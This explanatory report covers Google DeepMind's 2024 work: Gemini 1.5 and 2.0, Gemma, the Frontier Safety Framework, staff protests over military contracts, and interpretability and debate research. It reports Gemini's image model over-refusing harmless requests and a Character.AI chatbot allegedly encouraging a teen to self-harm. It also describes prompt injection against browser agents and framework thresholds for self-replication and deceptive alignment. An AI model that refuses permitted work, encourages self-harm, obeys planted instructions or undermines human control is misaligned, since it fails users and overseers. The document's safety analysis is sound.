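# Google DeepMind in 2024: Gemini, the Frontier Safety Framework and the Nobel Prize

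## Google DeepMind and its Gemini models in 2024

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It started as DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis stayed on as chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). DeepMind's managers later pressed for more autonomy. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended talks on greater independence in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021).

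In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described it more bluntly as a move to keep from falling behind. The merged laboratory's main product is Gemini, a family of AI models that handle text, images, sound and video.

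Gemini is built around a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, about three quarters of a word in English. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

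### Gemini 1.5 and the million-token window

Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, a week after releasing Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model until then. It released the mid-sized 1.5 Pro first. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Ultra with less computing power, and that it beat its direct predecessor, 1.0 Pro, on 87% of the benchmarks Google used in development. Google chose the tests and reported the results itself, but the reduction in computing power is plausible because the new design does less arithmetic for each token.

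That design is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the layers with several smaller networks, the "experts", and a router. For each token, the router scores every expert and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs in proportion to their scores. With two experts chosen, the output is y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x), where x is the token's internal representation, E₁ and E₂ are the experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their shares.

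Suppose a layer has 16 experts and uses two per token. The model can draw on the learned numbers of all 16 experts but does the arithmetic for only two on each token. It still has to keep all 16 in memory. The router learns how to score the experts during training, so nobody assigns one expert to law and another to French. Google (2024) told developers that the model routes "your request" to a group of experts. This is a slight simplification, because in the designs Google's researchers had published earlier, the router chooses experts for each token. Google's announcement did not include the number of experts in Gemini 1.5.

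Gemini 1.5 Pro's larger context window got more attention. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens. 1.5 Pro had 128,000 as standard, a limited group of developers and business customers could try a million, and Google had tested up to ten million in research. Google said a million tokens could hold more than 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio, an hour of video, or a program of over 30,000 lines. *Our next-generation model* (Willison, 2024), a programmer's blog post that reuses Google's title, estimated the text at about seven novels. At 350 words per page, it comes to about 2,000 pages. The figure for code is approximate, since Google also showed the model working on a prompt of more than 100,000 lines.

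Google used the Needle In A Haystack test to show that the model could make use of so much text. The tester inserts one sentence containing a particular fact into a long block of text, then asks the model a question that only that sentence answers. Repeating this with the sentence at different positions and the text at different lengths gives a grid of hits and misses. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in blocks as long as a million tokens.

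A model that lost track of the middle of a long document would fail this test, but the task is close to a keyword search. The model has to find one fact, which usually looks out of place, and the question tends to repeat the fact's wording. Someone who gives a model a long contract is more likely to want to know whether clause 12 contradicts clause 80, or whether anything is missing.

Independent researchers have since built harder tests than the plain needle test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. RULER (2024), by Hsieh and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, includes tasks with several needles at once, chains of references to follow and words to count. Almost all the models tested were near perfect on the plain needle test, but their scores dropped sharply on the harder tasks as the text grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the few that held up, though the tests stopped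 at 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of its advertised window. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, removed the wording shared by the question and the hidden sentence. The sentence might place a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. On that test even Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a large part of its score within 32,000 tokens. The million-token claim was sound for how much text the model could accept and search, but much weaker for how much it could reason over.

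Google had one result that required more than search. It gave 1.5 Pro a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. No single sentence in the manual contained the translation, so the model had to combine rules and vocabulary from different parts of it.

### The pause on pictures of people

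A week after the Gemini 1.5 announcement, Google was apologising for the image generator it had added to the Gemini app, its public chatbot, at the start of February. On 22 February it stopped the generator from making pictures of people, after users had spread historically false ones across the internet. The examples in Gizmodo (2024) include Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings.

The next day, a Google senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The app passed users' requests to an image model, Imagen 2. Image models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their training pictures, so a request that doesn't specify a person's looks can keep producing the same type of person. Because Google has users all over the world, it tuned the feature to show a range of people. Raghavan gave the example of a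 request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, where a user may well want to see that range.

The tuning made no exception for requests where showing a range of people is plainly wrong. The prompts "Vikings" and "a person walking a dog" both leave skin colour unspecified, so a system that checks only whether the user specified an ethnicity will vary the people in both, even though history determines what Vikings looked like. A popular theory at the time was that the app quietly added words about diversity to users' requests before passing them on. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean that or further training of the model, and did not confirm the theory.

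Raghavan also admitted that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. This caution is relevant to the complaint that did Google the most political damage, that Gemini would not draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the app as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Raghavan replied that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that picture.

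Some critics blamed the episode on a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith but clumsy attempt at variety, as Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported. Android Central's *Gemini's fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* took the second view, arguing that Google exists to make money and controversy does not help with that.

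The two readings can both be partly right. Google chose to tune for variety, and that choice reflects its priorities. Nobody at Google would have chosen to depict Nazis as Black, and those images look like an ordinary failure to test awkward cases. A few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the problem before launch. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. In late August, Google resumed generating pictures of people with a newer image model, at first for paying users.

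### Gemma

Google could withdraw the image feature in a day because the model ran on Google's own computers. It could not do the same with Gemma, a family of open-weight models first released on 21 February 2024, the day before the pause. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot fix a fault in their copies, watch how they use them or cut off someone who misuses them. The first two Gemma models were small, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and drew on the same research as Gemini. Gemma 2 followed in June, in sizes of 9 billion and 27 billion.

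Google therefore had to do its safety work on Gemma before release. It filtered personal information and other sensitive material out of the training text and used human feedback to train the models towards acceptable answers. Testers tried to provoke harmful output by hand and with automated attacks, and Google also checked for dangerous capabilities, as it did with Gemini. In its technical report, Google acknowledged that the release was irreversible and that the harms from open models were not yet well defined.

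Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects mainly against casual misuse, because anyone with the weights can undo it with a modest amount of retraining. Tests for dangerous capabilities give stronger evidence of safety. If a model cannot give useful help with an attack, removing its refusals will not change that, although someone could still teach it more with greater effort. The main protection for the 2024 Gemma models was probably their small size, and each stronger open-weight release has less of this protection. Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internals, and Google DeepMind's safety team made use of this with Gemma Scope.

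### Noam Shazeer and the Character.AI deal

Google also spent heavily on people in 2024. Noam Shazeer was the lead author of a 2017 Google paper on the sparsely gated mixture of experts, an earlier form of Gemini 1.5's design. He later left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021 with Daniel De Freitas, another former Google engineer. Its app let users talk to chatbots modelled on real or fictional people.

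In August 2024 both founders of Character.AI returned to Google with part of the company's research team. Character.AI also gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology, according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024). Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. It had not announced that figure, which PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* attributes to unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal. Shazeer, one of the founders, became a co-lead of Gemini.

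Google thus got the founders, some of the team and use of the technology without buying the company. US regulators would normally have reviewed a formal purchase of that size. Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid that review. The investigation was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. A Google spokesperson answered, accurately, that the company had "no ownership stake" and that Character.AI remained separate, but this arrangement was what worried regulators.

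Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals earlier in 2024, and Google made another in July 2025 with the coding company Windsurf. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that such "reverse acqui-hiring" appeared to be a way to evade antitrust scrutiny. They complained that the large companies take the star talent and discard the rest.

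Character.AI's later history gives that complaint some support, though the company also had troubles of its own. Families in several states sued it over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Google was also responsible, and Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were settling lawsuits by January 2026. One family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and had suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

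On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware to sell itself under court supervision. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close without a workable bid. CBS News pointed to the families' lawsuits in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On 4 November the court approved bidding rules for the sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The 2024 payout to its investors had valued the company at $2.5 billion.

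Noam Shazeer, who was at the centre of the deal, announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, less than two years after his return to Google, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

### Gemini 2.0 and the "agentic era"

In December 2024, Google announced Gemini 2.0 as a model for "the agentic era". Pichai wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that agentic models understand more of the world around the user, "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision". An agent carries out tasks such as opening a web page, filling in a form or editing code, while a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it.

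The first model released, 2.0 Flash, belonged to Google's fast, cheap line, but Google said it beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed. It could produce images and speech as well as text. More importantly for agents, it could call tools directly. It could run a Google search, execute code or use a function supplied by a developer, and then continue with the result.

Google showed three main prototypes, including Project Astra and Jules. Astra was an assistant on an Android phone that processed what the camera and microphone picked up. It could use Google Search, Lens and Maps, converse in mixed languages, and retain up to ten minutes of a session along with some earlier conversations. A small group was about to try it on prototype glasses. Jules was an assistant for programmers that worked inside GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. It could take a reported problem, plan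 a fix and carry it out under a developer's direction.

Project Mariner was an extension for the Chrome browser that processed the text, images and forms on the screen and then typed, scrolled and clicked to complete a task. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites. Google acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate. It could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it needed the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

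Those limits address mistakes and also a newer danger, prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages and emails may encounter instructions that someone planted there, for example to send the user's details to a stranger. A language model processes the planted text and the user's request in the same way, as tokens in its context window. Google wrote that it was working to make Mariner prioritise the user's instructions, but did not describe the problem as solved. In December 2024 the agentic era was still mostly a research programme, since only trusted testers had access to Mariner.

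Two years later, agents are part of Google's normal product range. Its recent releases include a hosting service for developers' agents, alongside Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon for deep reasoning and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for quick coding, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). However, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that the company was struggling that month to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of the laboratory.

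## The Frontier Safety Framework and the staff letter on military contracts

On 17 May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, its first rules for severe risks from future AI models. A letter dated the day before was circulating among its employees, asking the laboratory to stop supplying militaries. Both documents cited Google's AI Principles, first issued in 2018, which set out the uses of AI that Google will and will not pursue. The framework covers how dangerous a model's abilities are, but not which customers Google should refuse, which was the subject of the letter.

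### Three steps and seven thresholds

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the first version exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. They believed that models at the time could not pose the risks it covers.

The framework has three steps. Staff first identify how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to play a part in that harm. This minimum is called a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. They then run early warning evaluations, which are meant to detect when a model is nearing a CCL before it reaches one. If a model is nearing a CCL, staff draw up a response plan and add safeguards, which Google calls mitigations.

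Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains seven CCLs in four domains:

| Domain | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Gather resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself |
| Biosecurity | Give a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Give an expert significant help in developing a new and very dangerous one |
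| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | Automate AI research completely, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

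The definitions are short and set high thresholds. The autonomy level, for instance, describes a model capable of "acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain additional copies of itself" on rented hardware. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), compared several of the definitions to a five-alarm fire. High thresholds are tolerable if the tests detect early enough that a model is approaching them.

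Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training after a model's main training run. Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one number. A sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

The early warning test has to be easy enough that a model passes it in a round of testing before it reaches a CCL. If a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute, the test must be easy enough for it to pass by 10 units. A model that fails at 9 units can grow sixfold, to 54, and still be short of the CCL at the next test.

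This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, an assumption that matters more when the gap between tests is wide. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic was then promising to test at every fourfold rise and OpenAI at every twofold rise. Over a 64-fold rise, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

### What happens when a model passes the test

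Google DeepMind defined graded levels for two kinds of safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment mitigations stop people from misusing the released model.

The Frontier Safety Framework has five security levels. Level 0 is ordinary industry practice. At level 1, Google limits access to the weights of its most valuable models, and at level 2 it prevents most people outside the core research team from accessing them on their own. Level 3 allows access only from hardened workstations with extra logging. At level 4, almost no one can access the weights, and even a well-funded attacker would struggle to get them.

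The framework sets four deployment levels. Level 0 is the usual safety training and filters, and level 1 directs these safeguards at the particular dangerous ability. At level 2, Google has to show before release that the safeguards meet a set target, and a red team (testers who play the attacker) checks them. Level 3 would prevent users from accessing the ability at all, which Google DeepMind described as an open research problem.

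Suppose a new Gemini model triggers the early warning in a test of whether it can help amateurs with biological weapons, and the filters meant to block such help are months from ready. Google DeepMind wrote that in such a case it would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. If that test shows the model is still well short of the CCL, work can continue. Because a pause is only one of the two options, Mowshowitz was too generous in reading the passage as a promise to halt until the safeguards are in place. The firm part is the aim behind both options, which is that no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security and Google should not release one at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards.

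However, the first version did not define "appropriate". It had seven CCLs and two scales of safeguards, but nothing that connected them. An outsider could not tell whether the biology model in this example needed security level 1 or level 4, or therefore whether Google was ready to release it.

### Aims without commitments

Zachary Stein-Perlman, an early reviewer of the framework, made this missing link one of his main objections. He also noted that the framework repeatedly used "aim" and never "commit", and objected that it did not make clear whether "deployment" included use inside Google. A laboratory with a model that can speed up AI research would probably use it internally first, perhaps long before the public saw it. Deployment level 2 did include some monitoring of large internal deployments, but Google had not tied that level to any CCL. Mowshowitz agreed that the document was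 "weak and unambitious", though he thanked Google DeepMind for publishing one at all.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) replied for the safety team in October, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They conceded that the critics were right about the missing commitments, but argued that the science was young, that best practice would change, and that what matters is whether the work gets done. They had run and published tests on Gemini 1.5 that they considered "sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence".

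Those tests came from a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which the team called the broadest anyone had published. Much of the set tested models working as autonomous agents. The researchers also tried to measure how close a model was to succeeding at tasks it still failed, and asked expert forecasters to predict future abilities. Both would help provide early warning, which a pass-or-fail result does not. The team applied the evaluations to Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open-weight Gemma 2.

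The reply is fair for 2024. OpenAI had promised more frequent tests, yet it released GPT-4o that May without the risk scorecard its framework described. But tests on Gemini 1.5 are evidence only about that model. People want commitments for a later model that does come close to a critical capability level (CCL), when Google would lose a great deal by holding it back.

### Versions 2, 3 and 3.1

Google partly filled this gap in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a security level for each CCL, with the highest for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Before general release, Google would now write a safety case for misuse risks, a checkable argument that it had reduced them to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body would have to approve it. Google also added a first approach to deceptive alignment, in which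 an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google said it had already used the framework on Gemini 2.0.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, and the report was thin. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises of openness it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google said the report was delayed because the March release had been experimental. Gemini 2.5 Pro also crossed the framework's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the CCL itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, but it did not withdraw the model.

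*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3 that September. Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation, which Mowshowitz had noticed was missing from the first version. It also extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, which addresses much of Stein-Perlman's third complaint.

Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. Google also raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to guard against insiders and well-resourced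 criminal groups.

Some of the changes loosened the rules. Google no longer sets a fixed testing interval of every sixfold rise in effective compute. It now tests each new frontier model before its first external release, with an exception for some small trials, and then judges whether later versions have changed enough to need another full round. The first research CCL previously described a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. It now describes one that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial speed-up as the result. Google reasons that nobody is likely to try harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models, so its own progress is good evidence. This is a sensible way to measure, but the threshold is now crossed only after the acceleration has happened, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold below it.

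Google may also accept weaker security if rival models with similar abilities are no better protected, and for misuse risks it may treat rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason in favour of releasing a model. Securing one model does little good when an equally capable one is freely available, but every laboratory can make this argument about the others. If they all do, their standards fall to those of the least careful laboratory.

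In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research group GovAI welcomed the lower thresholds and stronger security but found the new section on governance thin, because it does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework does not require Google to bring in outside experts at any fixed point, and Google only "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated risk to the public. The procedure is much more detailed than it was in 2024, but Google still decides whether it has followed it.

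### The letter of 16 May 2024

Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the laboratory, signed the staff letter, according to TIME, which reviewed a copy and reported on it in August 2024. They wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but linked to a report on Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google's customers under the contract included Israel's Ministry of Defense.

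The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained an assurance that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped an independent ethics board would oversee this, but the board met only once. Google later replaced it with its company-wide AI Principles, and after the 2023 merger Google's cloud business began selling DeepMind's models.

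The AI Principles were narrower than the 2014 promise. Google pledged not to build weapons, or technology whose purpose contravenes accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also pledged to avoid AI likely to cause overall harm, except where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The Principles did not rule out military customers, so the signatories overstated when they wrote that "any involvement" with militaries went against them, though it did go against the promise DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014.

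Google replied that Nimbus was for ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud under its terms of service, and was not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or spying. One signatory called this "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". At a staff meeting in June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's rules legally bound its cloud customers. Her first assurance covered DeepMind's own projects, while the letter was mostly about customers' use of the technology. Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud. If so, it would struggle to enforce the rules Ibrahim cited. By August, Google had met none of the letter's three demands, according to four people with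 knowledge of the matter.

### From the lost pledge to the union drive

On 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2 of the framework, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Staff who objected to military work could no longer cite a written rule against weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the new Principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

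In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Critics feared that it could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed similar contracts. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

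Google said publicly that it was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies. Its spokeswoman added that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The staff worried that the phrase "any lawful purpose" leaves the law and the customer to set the limits.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she objected to the American and Israeli contracts and urged her colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human".

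Others turned to a union. In a May 2026 ballot open only to Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% voted to seek recognition. They wanted the old pledge restored, an independent ethics body, and the right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

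The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, the union would cover about 1,000 staff. A union officer accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees who want a union and those who do not.

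No ballot had taken place by 1 December, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a piece sympathetic to the union. Winning the vote would be easier for the unions than it would have been a year earlier, because rules in force since April 2026 require only a simple majority of the votes cast, as the British government explained in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

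Winning recognition might not get the staff what they want, though. According to Steinhorn, management says a recognised union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts Google signs. Google is probably right about the law, because recognition imposed under the British scheme normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. The organisers are relying more on being hard to replace than on legal bargaining rights.

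## The safety team's research: interpretability, debate, assistants and watermarking

The Frontier Safety Framework came out of a small research team inside a larger AI safety and alignment organisation. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, took charge of that organisation in early 2024. By October it had three parts, according to Shah and colleagues. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on aligning models with people who hold different values. The AGI Safety & Alignment team worked on risks to humanity's survival from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

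The AGI team said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. It had nearly doubled in under two years, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to October. Apart from the dangerous-capability tests, it had focused mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI. The team calls these methods amplified oversight, while most other researchers call them scalable oversight.

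### Gemma Scope

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, each list has 2,304 entries. Anyone with the weights can print these numbers, but a single entry rarely means anything by itself, because it may rise for French text, legal citations and several other unrelated things.

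The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model has more concepts to represent than the list has entries. It represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. The model adds together the patterns of the few concepts that matter at that moment, so the activations show only the total.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to split the total back into its parts. In August 2024 Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large free collection of them for the Gemma 2 models. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero:

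f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned numbers, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the matching entry of f(x), which is one of the SAE's components, sets how much of that direction to add.

JumpReLU produces the zeros by leaving a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise setting it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the inputs 0.4, 1.2 and -0.3 become 0, 1.2 and 0. The older ReLU rule sets only negative numbers to zero, so it would keep the 0.4. In Gemma Scope, each component has its own learned threshold.

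Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the number of active components multiplied by λ, a constant the researchers choose. In the three-number example, one component is active, so the penalty is λ. Letting the 0.4 through as well would double the penalty, so it would lower the loss only if it cut the squared error by more than λ. The loss doesn't reward components for being meaningful to people, but researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of the activations will use the model's own concepts.

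Training SAEs on every part of a model takes a lot of computing power, which had kept researchers outside the large companies from doing it. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million components in total. It covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. The team used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 model, and saved about 20 million gigabytes of activations to disk.

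### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Lieberum and colleagues warned that there was no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one. The team then tested whether SAEs helped with tasks people already care about, as they ought to if they find real concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on one such task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

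The researchers compared the SAE detectors with a linear probe, a very simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the sum is high enough. They trained both kinds of detector on the same labelled prompts, then tested them on different datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty text in capitals. They expected the SAE detectors to do better on these tests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful components should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

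The linear probe did better instead. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, it ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single SAE component could not fit the training data. One using about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the SAE was losing information that mattered for the task.

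SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. A component that responded to question marks separated the two training sets well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. The comparison therefore slightly understates the usefulness of SAEs, though Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the flaw by other means.

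The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much into it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test what the team thought it did. He argued that even a perfect SAE might perform worse than a linear probe, because a detector built on a few clear concepts would not necessarily generalise better than one built on many. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, said he valued methods like SAEs because they learn without labels, which he considered the only way to find something new.

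I think most readers would agree that Marks is right about the experiment, because a probe trained on labelled examples has the advantage wherever good labels exist.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team's interpretability work, replied that several attempts to use SAEs besides that experiment had also failed, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if the tool were as powerful as people had hoped. The two sides were closer than they first appeared, since Marks compared SAEs to clustering, a way of sorting data into rough groups, and did not expect them to find a model's "true representational directions".

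In December 2025 Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection for the Gemma 3 models. The team had said it would keep SAEs as one tool among others, so the release did not contradict its decision.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic doubt about SAEs by comparing ordinary ones with versions that had their directions or activation patterns tied to random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). In the more realistic setting of a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. One of the three was JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope.

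The version that matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability was only partly random. Training could tilt each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for a good deal of learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The result casts more doubt on the scores than on the SAEs, since a high score does not show that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

### Debate

Amplified oversight works on a model's answers rather than its internals. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of those answers, which stops working once the judges cannot tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally strong AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

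*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, July 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge questions it, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the answers. The judges, which stood in for humans, were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

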